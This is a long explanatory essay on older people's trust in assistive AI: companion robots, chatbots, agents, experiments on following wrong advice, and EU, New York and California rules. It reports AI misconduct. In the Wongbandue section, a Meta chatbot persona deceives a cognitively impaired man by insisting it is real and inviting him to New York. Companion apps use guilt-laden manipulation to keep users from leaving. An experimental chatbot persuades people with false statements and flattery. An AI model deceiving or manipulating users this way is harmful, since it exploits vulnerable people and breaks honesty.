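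The company's measure of trust would not reveal such a problem. Broadbent and colleagues write that trust between user and robot can be classified by how often, how consistently, in how many ways and how deeply the user talks to it, but these are measures of use. A woman who chats to ElliQ all day but checks every reminder against her pill box would score as highly as one who follows its suggestions without checking. The software also changes every three or four weeks, so what a user has learned about its weaknesses may be out of date.

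### Willingness to use a companion in Singapore

Researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design studied what makes older people willing to use a chatbot companion. According to Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’*, 140 people aged 60 to 89 had one session with Ami Chat, a talking chatbot with a cartoon avatar of a warm-hearted Singaporean woman. They then said whether they would use such a chatbot in daily life. Standard predictors, such as ease of use and health, explained 26% of the variation in their answers. How authentic the chatbot seemed, how human it seemed, and how closely the exchange resembled talking to a friend explained another 27%.

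People were more willing to use Ami Chat if it seemed authentic and the conversation felt close and mutual. Among people who felt equally close to the chatbot, those who found it more human-like were less willing to use it. Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026) leaves out that this comparison is between people who felt equally close. If seeming human also makes a conversation feel closer, a more human-like chatbot could still attract more users overall. The study also did not vary the chatbot's design, so it shows how people's impressions of one chatbot were related, not what effect a less human-like version would have.

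Willingness to use a chatbot also does not show that a person's trust in it is well calibrated. "Authentic" here means that the chatbot felt genuine and responsive, which is possible even when it gives false information. People who rated their health less positively were more willing to use it, so some of the keenest users may be those whom bad advice could harm most.

Users ask such companions for advice. A 69-year-old retired banker told Mikhail (2025) that she uses a later version of the chatbot at least once a week, usually for ideas about how to enjoy life. Poor suggestions about that are fairly harmless, but users might also ask the same chatbot about a new pain or a letter from the bank.

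### A chatbot that claimed to be real

Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef in New Jersey, was 76 and had been cognitively impaired since a stroke nearly a decade earlier. He had recently got lost while walking in his neighbourhood. A Reuters investigation published in August 2025 describes his conversations on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona. In romantic messages, the chatbot repeatedly told him it was real, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York.

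One evening in March 2025, he set out with a suitcase to meet her. He brushed off his wife's questions about whom he was visiting, and the family could not persuade him to stay. Hurrying to catch a train in the dark, he fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died after three days on life support.

Meta declined to comment on his death or explain why it let chatbots tell users they were real people. It said that Big sis Billie was not Kendall Jenner, whose likeness it had used for an earlier version, and did not purport to be her. Reuters found the persona still flirting with users four months after he died. It also revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had permitted romantic conversations with children, a provision Meta removed after Reuters asked about it. Senators called for an investigation, and in September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into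 companion chatbots from Meta and six other companies. The guidelines and the inquiry drew attention mainly to children, although the man who died was an adult with a cognitive impairment.

Meta did not sell Big sis Billie as an assistive device, and nobody had recommended it to Wongbandue as a treatment for loneliness. His death shows that such an outcome is possible, but one case is not enough to estimate how often it happens. It also does not show that loneliness was the cause. He lived with his wife, and his impairment may explain his belief at least as well as loneliness does.

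The case shows a weakness in relying on a second monitor. His wife was at home and suspected that something was wrong, but she did not know he was going to meet a chatbot. The daughter in the fall-alarm example gets an alert when the detector reports a fall, but a family gets no alert when a companion invites its user to another city, and most people would not want their private conversations forwarded to relatives.

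### Reminders that the companion is a machine

Wongbandue's chat had a notice at the top that AI had generated the messages, but the first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" also appeared in small type under the persona's name. Despite both disclosures, the chatbot repeatedly claimed that Billie was real. A label can hardly work if the chatbot can contradict it, so a rule against claiming to be human is at least as important as the notice. Someone with a poor memory also needs a notice that stays in view.

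Even a clear AI label may leave much of the emotional response intact. In Zou and Huang's survey, all the AI characters carried labels, yet lonelier viewers still felt the characters' presence more strongly. A companion may therefore be able to comfort people without deceiving them. In the experiments Faces Magazine describes, the relief did not depend on believing the chatbot was human. However, labelling may reduce the closeness people feel. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) cites a study in which AI created closeness better than humans did, but only when the researchers labelled it as human.

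The timing and wording of a reminder can make it hurtful. Shi and colleagues' participants disliked chatbots that began warmly and then switched to a disclaimer. One woman said that when the chatbot calls itself "just so and so", she feels "totally being wiped off". A man described such moments as a reality check that distracted him from his emotional state. Participants preferred quieter signals, such as a blinking warning sign or an indicator that changes gradually as the conversation becomes more sensitive. Shi and colleagues did not test these suggestions, which came from interviews.

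Some laws now require AI companions to disclose that they are machines, but this corrects only the mistaken belief that they are human. Disclosure might have helped Wongbandue realize that nobody was waiting for him in New York. Someone who already knows that ElliQ is a robot would still need another way to check whether a medication reminder is right.

### Less human-like design and contact with people

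Making a companion look less human may do little to prevent overtrust. ElliQ's makers shaped it like a lamp, but many users still considered it a friend, and Broadbent and colleagues call it "herself" in their account of the survey. In the 21-day chatbot trial, people who wanted social connection anthropomorphised the chatbot more, so how human a companion seems depends partly on what the user is looking for.

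The way a companion talks may be easier to change, and toning down companion-like behaviour may not reduce trust much. In *CompanionSim* (2026), people from several countries rated chatbots that behaved like companions as less likeable and trustworthy, and the drop tended to be larger among older people. The effects were very small, though, and ratings of example conversations may differ from how someone feels after using a companion for a year. None of this research shows that a plainer chatbot helps older users tell good suggestions from bad ones.

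Encouraging contact with people seems more likely to reduce both loneliness and overtrust. The Japanese robot carried messages from staff and relatives, and the smart-speaker routine included calls. Relatives who call every week may also notice when someone is planning a strange trip. Fewer ElliQ survey respondents agreed that it helped them connect with other people (56%) than felt less lonely in its company (80%).

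A suggestion to contact other people has to come at the right time. In Shi and colleagues' study, several participants felt rejected when chatbots told them, in the middle of an emotional conversation, to turn to friends. One woman who lived alone said that she might have a breakdown if the chatbot refused to go on and she had nobody else. Participants were more open to a choice between continuing, stopping and looking for help elsewhere. ElliQ can propose a video call on a quiet afternoon, which avoids the problem because the user is not in distress and the relative she calls is probably awake. Someone in serious danger still needs to be referred to a person, even if that feels like rejection.

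Companies also have a commercial reason to keep users talking. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used manipulative messages, including appeals to guilt, when people tried to say goodbye. The messages increased engagement, so a company that measured trust by how long and how often people talk to its product would record an increase in trust.

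## General-purpose chatbots as advisers

People also ask general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini about a new pain or a letter from the bank. These chatbots run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce plausible replies. If the woman with the blood-pressure tablets asks one whether she can take a painkiller with them, the answer will probably be just as clear and polite when it is wrong as when it is right.

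A fall detector does one job, so its owner can learn how it tends to fail. A chatbot will attempt almost any task, and its errors can be uncommon and hard to predict. It might explain ten medicines correctly and get the eleventh wrong, and a user can infer little from its good recipes about how well it handles pensions. Some chatbots can also work as agents that carry out tasks such as sending emails or filling in web forms, and their errors may cause harm before the user has read anything.

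Many older people already ask chatbots about their health. In *Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?* (2026), Reading Turchioe, Shamnath and colleagues surveyed 574 American adults aged 50 and over and found that 63% used ChatGPT for medical information. People with inadequate health literacy had more than twice the odds of using it this way, and they are presumably less able to spot a mistake. The survey recruited people through an online research platform, so the share among all older Americans is probably lower.

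### Trust ratings across four generations

In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) showed 1,485 American adults aged 18 to 77 a simulated chatbot. Each participant clicked to send 20 ready-made questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking, and received scripted answers. About half also heard a synthetic female voice read the answers. After each answer, participants rated its accuracy and risk and said whether they would check it elsewhere. At the end, they rated the system as a whole.

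The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, found the system less trustworthy than participants did on average. Baby boomers, aged 58 to 77, did not reliably differ from the average. "Emotional trust", measured by how many of four statements participants endorsed, rose with age. The statements included that the system was honest and that it acted in the user's best interest. But the increase between ages 30 and 70 was well under a quarter of one statement, and the four answers were only loosely related, so Cohn and colleagues advise caution.

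Baby boomers and the youngest group both rated the individual answers as less accurate than the average participant did. These lower ratings suggest slight undertrust, since all the answers were accurate to the best of the researchers' knowledge. Because the experiment included no inaccurate answers, it can't show whether participants could tell them from accurate ones.

Hearing the on-screen text read aloud made it seem more accurate, with no sign that the effect varied with age. The voice read exactly the words on the screen, so it gave listeners no reason to trust them more. People who use a smart speaker hear such a voice every time they ask a question.

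Older participants said they were more likely than younger ones to check answers about health and medication, and less likely to check those about cooking, travel and careers. This is sensible. If one answer in 100 is wrong and a check that would find the error takes five minutes, checking is worthwhile when a mistake would do more harm than the loss of about eight hours. A bad drug combination can easily do that much harm, unlike a failed cake. However, people may check less often than they say they would, and nobody in the study was over 77.

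Other studies also give little support to the idea that older people are especially credulous. In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a Polish social-media survey, average trust among people who had used AI for health questions was 4.21 out of 5 at ages 25 to 34 and 1.76 at 65 and over. Age accounted for more than half of the variation in how respondents ranked on trust, which is unusually large for an attitude survey, so the result needs to be replicated before it is relied on. In *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, the likelihood that people changed a decision after AI advice fell by 0.36 percentage points with each year of age, or about 11 points over 30 years. *Age, Anger, and Gratitude*, an experiment on taking advice in general, found no association with age among 136 adults.

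Çelik, Kulla and Stypińska (2025), in *Trust Formation in Healthcare AI*, asked twelve older people in Berlin what shaped their trust in healthcare AI. At a one-day workshop, the participants tried a symptom-checker app and discussed videos of hospital monitoring and household robots. They trusted some abilities, such as analysing medical images, but stressed that a human must supervise the system. They also wanted to know whose data had gone into it and how it reached decisions. Good experiences with earlier technology, gradual exposure in low-stakes settings, and local development with clear accountability made trust easier. Twelve people at a workshop can't represent older Germans. Still, human supervision, their main condition, is hard to provide for a chatbot used at home, where the only person supervising it is usually the one asking for advice.

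### Right and wrong advice about health and money

One survey, *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), did include wrong advice. Its 115 adult participants saw 15 short exchanges in which a chatbot gave advice about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn or a feverish child. The researchers judged ten pieces of advice right and five wrong, but no clinician checked their judgement. On average, 75.2% of participants thought the right advice was accurate, and 22.6% thought the wrong advice was. The most convincing wrong advice was about the headache, and 36% believed it.

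That gap is twice as large as the one the Indian health workers showed on routine questions, but the study's design may have widened it. Each health problem appeared three times, so participants could compare different advice about the same symptom, whereas someone at home usually sees one answer. Age was not associated with trust, but only 19 participants were 55 or over, too few to show much about old age.

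Knowledge probably protects people more than youth does. In the study of Indian health workers, Wadhwa and colleagues noticed that those with more experience and education tended to follow incorrect advice less often. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot was wrong, users who trusted it more gave less accurate answers, while those who knew more about chatbots gave more accurate ones. So even a retired nurse who can judge advice about drugs may miss errors typical of chatbots, such as invented references.

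The best evidence on financial advice comes from people who are still working. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 employed members of South Korean pension plans to divide an imaginary pension balance among eleven products. Each person then saw one of two fixed AI recommendations, either aggressive or conservative, and could revise their choice. About 81% revised it, nearly all of them towards the recommendation and typically by about half the suggested amount. Overall, the two groups' final portfolios differed by 37% as much as the two recommendations did.

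Each person saw a randomly chosen recommendation, so two savers with identical needs could end up with different levels of risk. Moving only halfway toward the recommendation limited the harm from unsuitable advice but also gave up half the benefit of good advice. A retired person would have less time to recover from a bad choice, though the experiment doesn't show whether retired people would move further.

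### Arguing against an older person's judgement

A chatbot can also challenge an opinion someone already holds. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, tested this with 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83. They judged two well-known moral dilemmas in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless they divert it towards one person with a switch or, in the second dilemma, stop it by pushing a man off a footbridge. They gave their judgements on a six-point scale, watched a video of ChatGPT producing an argument for the opposite view, read the argument aloud and judged again.

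In the switch dilemma, 39% of the older participants and 23% of the younger ones changed sides. In the footbridge dilemma, 41% of the older participants and 32% of the younger ones did. The overall age difference in changing sides could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The older group moved reliably further along the scale than the younger group in the switch dilemma, but not in the footbridge dilemma. Older participants who changed sides in the footbridge dilemma had lower scores on nine of ten cognitive tests than those who didn't, but there was no such pattern in the switch dilemma.

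General trust in AI did not predict who reversed their judgement. People were more likely to reverse it if they had found it difficult and, in the switch dilemma, if they had been less confident in it. But lack of confidence can't explain the age difference in reversals, because the older participants were more confident in their first judgements than the younger participants were. Prior experience might contribute to the difference, since 84% of the younger group and only 12% of the older group had used such a chatbot before. However, experience did not predict reversals.

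Tamura and colleagues ask in their paper's subtitle whether older people were saving mental effort (cognitive offloading) or were susceptible to persuasion, but they acknowledge that their design can't separate the two. The design also can't rule out that people conformed, or sensibly reconsidered after hearing a good argument. Another experiment could vary the quality of the arguments. People who adopt the chatbot's view to save effort should accept weak and strong arguments about equally often, while people who weigh the arguments should accept strong ones more often.

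It is also unclear how much the chatbot itself influenced people's answers, because no participants heard the same argument from a person or answered twice without hearing an argument. Neither dilemma has a correct answer, so changing sides was not an error, whereas the people who believed a robot over the medication time they remembered were deciding a matter of fact.

### Assistants that are always wrong

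Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used questions that do have correct answers. In three experiments, American undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. For the first four conversations, the researchers instructed a "helpful" chatbot to argue for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one to argue for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the chatbot always argued against the participant's own answer. Some participants received feedback after each conversation telling them the correct answer. The table shows how often participants adopted the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation.

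| Chatbot's record | Feedback | Unsure participants | Confident participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four right | Yes | 95% | 67% |
| Four wrong | Yes | 61% | 21% |
| Four right | No | 90% | 38% |
| Four wrong | No | 89% | 48% |

Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no reliable difference to how often people followed it. With feedback, people followed the unhelpful chatbot much less often, but it still persuaded 61% of the unsure participants. This is a striking failure, because people can get every two-option question right by choosing the opposite of what an always-wrong adviser recommends.

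The unsure and confident columns come from different samples, and comparing 61% with 21% requires some care. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of unsure participants, who were doing little more than guessing, would have switched by chance, compared with about 3% of confident participants. The unhelpful chatbot therefore increased switching by roughly 20 percentage points above chance in both groups, although the increase was not quite statistically significant in the confident group. The chatbot was also right in half of the unsure group's final conversations, but always wrong in the confident group's.

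Confidence also affected whether people could tell right arguments from wrong ones. Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and estimated that participants who were 50% confident adopted right answers only about 1 percentage point more often than wrong ones. For those who were 90% confident, the difference was about 17 points. Most of this difference arose because correct participants were much harder to mislead when they were confident, while confident participants who were mistaken were still fairly easy to correct.

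The experiments did not study older adults. The undergraduates had a mean age of about 21, and participants in a fourth experiment, recruited online, had a mean age of 37. The researchers also told the chatbot to be as persuasive as it could, even if that meant making false statements, whereas an everyday chatbot is usually right and seldom argues as forcefully when it is wrong.

Even so, an older person who is losing confidence in her memory may resemble the unsure students. If she asks a chatbot whether she has already paid the gas bill, she has no firm belief to set against a wrong answer. Following a chatbot with access to her bank records may still be her best choice, but she would have little chance of noticing when it was wrong. Feedback might also help her less, since she would have to remember it, while the students received theirs within minutes. Someone who is unaware of her memory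 loss may be confident and mistaken, and the results give some hope that a chatbot could correct her.

### Helping people notice a wrong answer

Of the possible remedies, feedback on past errors has the clearest experimental support, but people get little of it in daily life. If a chatbot gets one answer in 100 wrong, and the woman asks it three questions a day and later learns the truth about one answer in ten, she will discover an error about once every 11 months. Starting with harmless questions, as the Berlin participants suggested, would make her familiar with the chatbot but would rarely expose its mistakes. She would learn more from published error rates for the kind of question she is asking, or from a pharmacist who goes through a sample of her medication questions with her. They could write down the errors they find so that she doesn't have to remember them.

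Jones and colleagues found that reliance on the chatbot started high and fell only when people saw evidence of its errors. Knowing that errors were possible had much less effect. The researchers warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct, but without feedback the unhelpful chatbot still persuaded 89% of those who were unsure. Similarly, Denecke and Gabarron found that disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. A disclaimer attached to every answer doesn't help people tell which answers to doubt.

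Statements of uncertainty could calibrate trust better if the chatbot expressed more doubt when it was more likely to be wrong, but users also have to notice the doubt. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative. A statement such as "I am not sure about this dose, so ask your pharmacist before you take it" would probably work better than "may" or "might", because the user would know what to do.

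Asking users for their own answer first gives them something to compare with the chatbot's. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people's first decisions differed from the AI's in 74% of cases where it was wrong and only 11% of cases where it was right, so disagreement was a useful warning. The study included too few AI errors to show whether people who decided first were better at rejecting them.

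If those rates applied to a chatbot that is wrong once in 100 answers, its user would disagree with about 11 answers in every 100. Only about one disagreement in 15 would be the chatbot's mistake, so the user should respond to a disagreement by checking the answer, not rejecting it. Checking those 11 answers would catch roughly three quarters of the errors. But in face matching, people can see the evidence. If a user has no idea whether two drugs are safe together, asking for her answer first can only show that she can't judge the chatbot's. Everyone in the trolley experiment had also committed to an answer, and that did not make them impossible to sway.

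Explanations and richer displays can make advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to spot. In one condition of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed 67.8% of correct advice and 56.2% of incorrect advice. In another, they followed 77.4% and 64.6%. They relied on the AI more in the second condition, but the gap between correct and incorrect advice hardly changed, at about 12 and 13 percentage points. Choi and colleagues found that adding a short rationale to a pension recommendation made no detectable difference to how far people followed it.

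Removing the explanation can also leave trust poorly calibrated. Jones and colleagues replaced some conversations with a bare statement of the chatbot's answer, which people followed less often overall. But in the early rounds without feedback, they accepted 25% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones when given only the statement, compared with 81% and 48% in conversation. Participants had firm views on those questions, so a conversation may have given them something to test against what they knew.

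Older people may also prefer explanations for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) showed 140 older adults storyboards of a voice assistant that explained its reminders and emergency alerts. Participants preferred an agreeable manner regardless of the evidence the assistant cited. In emergencies, they particularly valued explanations based on current readings from sensors in the home. This preference is useful because people can check such explanations, for example by looking at a stove that the assistant reports is on. An agreeable tone does not help them check a claim, and in Jones and colleagues' transcripts, early flattery was associated with more successful persuasion toward both true and false answers.

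A link to a source helps only if the source supports the answer and the user opens it, which she may not do. *The Decision to Verify* cites an earlier study of medical questions in which people with access to AI checked facts significantly less and performed worse. A link to the exact sentence in the leaflet for an older user's medicine would take less effort to use than a list of ten websites, and would let her check the answer against something the chatbot didn't write.

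### Agents and actions that cannot be undone

Someone using an agent has to monitor its actions as well as its advice. She can ignore a chatbot's bad advice about a bill, but if an agent pays the wrong company, she has to get the money back. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students who used a general-purpose agent for five kinds of task. The students let it find files and plan on its own, but wanted to confirm emails before it sent them. They tolerated imperfect work more readily than unauthorised actions that they couldn't reverse or that other people could see. The agent didn't let them inspect its planned steps, set permissions for each action or read a structured log afterwards.

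How much older adults want an AI agent to do seems to depend on their memory. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025), healthy older adults wanted to control an agent that worked quietly in the background. Those with memory problems wanted it to take an active role and speak up for them, apparently because they feared that the people making decisions for them might not know or respect their wishes. So the people least likely to notice the agent's mistakes wanted it to do the most. These were stated preferences, which might change once people have lived with such an agent.

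That fear also complicates the obvious safeguard of having a relative approve the agent's actions. A woman who wants an agent to defend her wishes against her daughter's won't want her daughter to have a veto. She could choose someone else, or decide while her memory is still good which actions need a second person's approval. She might require it for large payments to new recipients but not for her weekly shopping.

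Asking a user to confirm an action protects her only to the extent that she can recognise a wrong one. Suppose an agent proposes 100 payments a year, two of them wrong, and she approves 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. She will then stop about ten right payments and, on average, fewer than one wrong one. Confirmation may still be worthwhile, because a right payment can go out the next day, while the money from a wrong one may be gone. In this example, it does more good than harm if a wrong payment is more than about 12 times as bad as a delayed one. Confirming an action that she could easily undo, such as moving a file, would mostly be a nuisance. If requests are frequent, she could also get into the habit of pressing "yes" without reading.

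When an agent asks an older user to approve a payment, the request should include facts that don't come from the agent. "Pay the electricity bill?" encourages the user to agree. They have a better chance of stopping a duplicate payment if the message includes their bank's record that they paid the same company the same amount on Tuesday. The bank could also hold payments to new recipients until the next morning, giving the user a few hours to cancel an otherwise irreversible payment. They could use that time to find the paper bill or call the company on the number printed on an old bill, rather than one the agent supplies.

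## Laws on who must watch the system

Laws can require safeguards such as a bank's overnight hold on payments or a carer waiting in the hallway, but they usually make either the manufacturer of a system or an organisation that uses it responsible for catching errors. When an older person buys a device and uses it alone at home, no organisation is operating it.

### Exploiting age or disability

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI, sets stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk, and requires some systems to disclose that they are AI. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the text as amended in July 2026. Article 5 bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system aims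 to materially distort someone's behaviour, or does so, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

A regulator doesn't have to prove that a company meant to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough. The ban also covers selling such a system, so it protects people who buy one for themselves. A companion system designed to talk users with dementia into sending money would probably break the ban. A reminder device that causes a double dose because its log is incomplete probably would not, however serious the harm, because it doesn't exploit the user's age or memory problems.

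### A private buyer is not a deployer

Article 14 covers ordinary errors, but only in high-risk systems. Manufacturers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system. Such awareness may not help much, though, since a general warning did little for the unsure students in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

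Article 26 requires the "deployer" of a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also monitor the system, report risks and suspend its use if it seems dangerous. The Act defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional use.

Suppose two 80-year-old women have the same high-risk medication dispenser. One bought hers, while the other got hers from a home-care company that sets the schedule and reads the log. The law would assign the duties as follows.

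| Duty | Dispenser she bought | Dispenser from the care company |
|---|---|---|
| Design it for human oversight | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| Appoint a competent overseer | Nobody | Care company |
| Monitor it after sale | Manufacturer | Manufacturer and care company |
| Keep logs for at least six months | Manufacturer, if it controls them | Whichever of the two controls them |

The care company is probably a deployer because it manages the dispenser. A shop that only sells dispensers is not, and a charity that gives them away and has no further involvement with them is harder to classify. A daughter who enters her mother's schedule is acting privately, so she has no duties under the Act.

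The exemption for private users makes sense, because it would be unreasonable to penalise an 80-year-old for failing to monitor her own dispenser. But the duty to appoint an overseer doesn't pass to anyone else. Article 14 lets manufacturers provide for oversight through features built into the product, measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Without a deployer, only the built-in features can help. Manufacturers that sell to private buyers should arguably have to build in more of them, but the Act doesn't explicitly require this. It also defines instructions for use as information for the deployer, so a manufacturer could write them for a nurse rather than for the older person using the product.

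Article 9, on risk management, may be the most useful provision for a private buyer. It requires manufacturers to consider the setting in which people will probably use the system and, "as appropriate", whether it could harm vulnerable groups. A company that sells dispensers mainly to people over 75 would find it hard to argue that it didn't expect some users to have poor memories.

Article 26 may not make the care company's client much safer at eight in the evening, because it doesn't require the overseer to be present or to watch continuously. A nurse who reviews the log every Monday might satisfy it. Her review would help her notice a pattern of missed doses but would not prevent a double dose on Tuesday.

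### Which devices count as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess that product. These laws cover medical devices, so a dispenser could qualify, but a reminder app might not if its manufacturer doesn't present it as a medical device.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the Act's definition of a safety component. Under the regulation, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant only for user assistance or convenience don't count, but the amended Act still includes systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. A manufacturer might describe a reminder feature as a convenience even though its failure could cause someone to miss an insulin dose.

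Cars are on a separate list of products to which Articles 14 and 26 don't apply directly. The amendments also moved machinery to that list. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes this change as a move to a "sectoral approach". Oversight of driver assistance, and of care robots that count as machinery, will therefore depend on the laws for cars and machines. A powered wheelchair that is a medical device could come under different rules from a robot that fetches water.

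Other systems are high-risk because of what they are for. The Act's list of such uses includes AI that classifies emergency calls or decides how urgently to send help, so software that ranks fall alarms for an ambulance service could qualify. The list doesn't mention fall detectors or medication reminders. It does include systems that infer emotions from biometric data, so a companion robot that reads its user's mood from her face could be subject to stricter rules than a medication reminder app.

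### Duties that apply now and duties that wait

Most of the duties that would help older people with faulty devices do not apply yet.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on exploiting age or disability | 2 February 2025 |
| Disclosure that a system is AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Oversight of high-risk uses on the Act's list | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight of high-risk AI in medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

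The EU had planned to apply the last two rules in August 2026 and August 2027. According to the amending regulation, the EU delayed them because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

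The delay may have lasting effects, because a system already on the market when the rules start to apply must comply only if its design later changes significantly. Someone who buys a dispenser in 2027 could use it for ten years without the oversight rules ever applying to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

Care companies already have a duty to support their staff's understanding of AI, but nobody has to train private buyers. Companies that provide AI systems that interact directly with people must ensure that those people know they are dealing with AI by the first interaction at the latest. The rule doesn't apply if the use of AI would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person in that setting. Under the Act's preamble, companies should consider age and disability when a system is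 intended for vulnerable groups. The disclosure rule doesn't require reminders, however, so a user who forgets that she is dealing with AI may not be told again.

The oversight rules have no enforcement record because they don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament briefing, enforcement of the rules already in force began in August 2026. The Commission must report on how well supervision works by 2 August 2028. The rules for medical devices take effect that same day, so the report will come too early to show whether those rules help anyone at home.

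### New York and California

Two American states have laws aimed specifically at AI companions. New York's has applied since November 2025 and California's SB 243 since January 2026. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has the full texts as *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) and *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025).

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
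| When adults must be told they are not talking to a human | Always | If a reasonable person would be misled |
| How often | At the start, but no more than once a day, then every three hours in a continuing conversation | No repeat required |
| Known minors | Same as adults | Always told, with a reminder every three hours |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Referral to a crisis service | Referral to a crisis service |
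| Who can take legal action | Attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day | Injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Separate rules for cognitive impairment | None | None |

New York's definition covers systems that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. The companion robot ElliQ seems to fit. A general-purpose chatbot might not, even if someone uses it as a companion. California's definition depends more on whether a system can meet social needs and sustain a relationship. It excludes smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response.

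Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, told Gothamist (*NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*) that people may know a companion is AI and still begin to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts this. But an older woman who has six 20-minute conversations a day would hear the notice only once a day, because none lasts three hours. The law allows a spoken notice, which helps people with poor sight. Neither law expressly forbids a companion from contradicting the notice a minute later.

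California's test excludes some of the people who most need to be told that a chatbot is not human. If a reasonable person would recognize this but a man with dementia would not, the company has no duty to tell him. New York avoids this problem by requiring companies to notify every user.

Both laws treat users as at risk only when they mention suicide or self-harm. Neither requires a response when someone with a poor memory asks whether to take another tablet or, like Thongbue Wongbandue, sets out to meet a chatbot in another city. The referral goes to the user, so relatives may not know about it.

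California has since added protections for children. Eichen and Leong (2026) report in *Adam's Law* that companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. A company that prefers not to check ages might therefore give an 80-year-old the same protections as a 15-year-old. Some of these might suit the older user, but lawmakers did not design them for someone with memory loss.

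Little official information about how well either law works is likely to appear soon. New York's law doesn't require companies to publish or report anything. Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* notes that users cannot sue under it, so enforcement depends on the attorney general. California requires companies to publish their crisis protocols and, from July 2027, to report each year how many crisis referrals they make. The reports can't include personal information about users, so they won't show how many of those users were older or whether the referrals helped.

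### Testing devices with the people who will use them

Testing before sale can help private buyers because it doesn't depend on a deployer. In the United States, a product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or function. Manufacturers generally have to check that such a device meets its users' needs. In 2016 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended human-factors testing when a mistake in using the device could cause serious harm. It advised manufacturers to test the finished design in realistic conditions, with at least 15 people from each distinct group of intended users.

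A test of that size can find common problems but easily misses rare ones. If a proportion $p$ of users would make a certain mistake, the chance of seeing it at least once among 15 people is

$$1 - (1-p)^{15}.$$

A test with 15 participants has a 79% chance of catching a mistake that one user in ten would make, but only a 14% chance of catching one that one in a hundred would make. The choice of participants matters as much as their number. If a manufacturer treats all adults as a single group, the 15 participants might include two people over 75 and nobody with mild cognitive impairment. The FDA's guidance lists memory and other cognitive abilities among the characteristics to consider, but the manufacturer makes the first decision about who the intended users are.

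Such tests may also show only that people can operate a device that works correctly. To find out whether an older user would catch a wrong dose, the manufacturer would have to include wrong doses in the test. Even then, an afternoon's laboratory test can't show how closely she would check the device after six months without an error.

Many assistive products fall outside these rules. A companion robot or smart speaker sold without medical claims is usually not a medical device, and neither is a car, but a powered wheelchair is. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is exempt by law, and the FDA generally doesn't enforce its device rules for low-risk wellness products. Two products with the same sensor could be treated differently because one manufacturer claims to detect a disease and the other claims only to support wellbeing.

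The 2014 edition of the international standard ISO 13482 covers non-medical robots that carry out household tasks, assist movement or carry people. Manufacturers who follow it should remove hazards through design where possible, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. This order suits people who forget warnings. The standard also covers harm from a robot's wrong autonomous decisions, but it deals mainly with physical safety and is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. ISO has since drafted a revision that extends it to service robots more generally.

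### Should older users have special protection?

Supporters of special protection can point to the treatment of children. CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media and AI chatbots* (2026) describes California's newest rules as aimed at protecting children. Lawmakers don't expect children to judge every risk for themselves. Some people with dementia are no better able to, and unlike most children, they may live alone. The ban in Article 5 already reflects the risk that companies will exploit vulnerabilities linked to age or disability.

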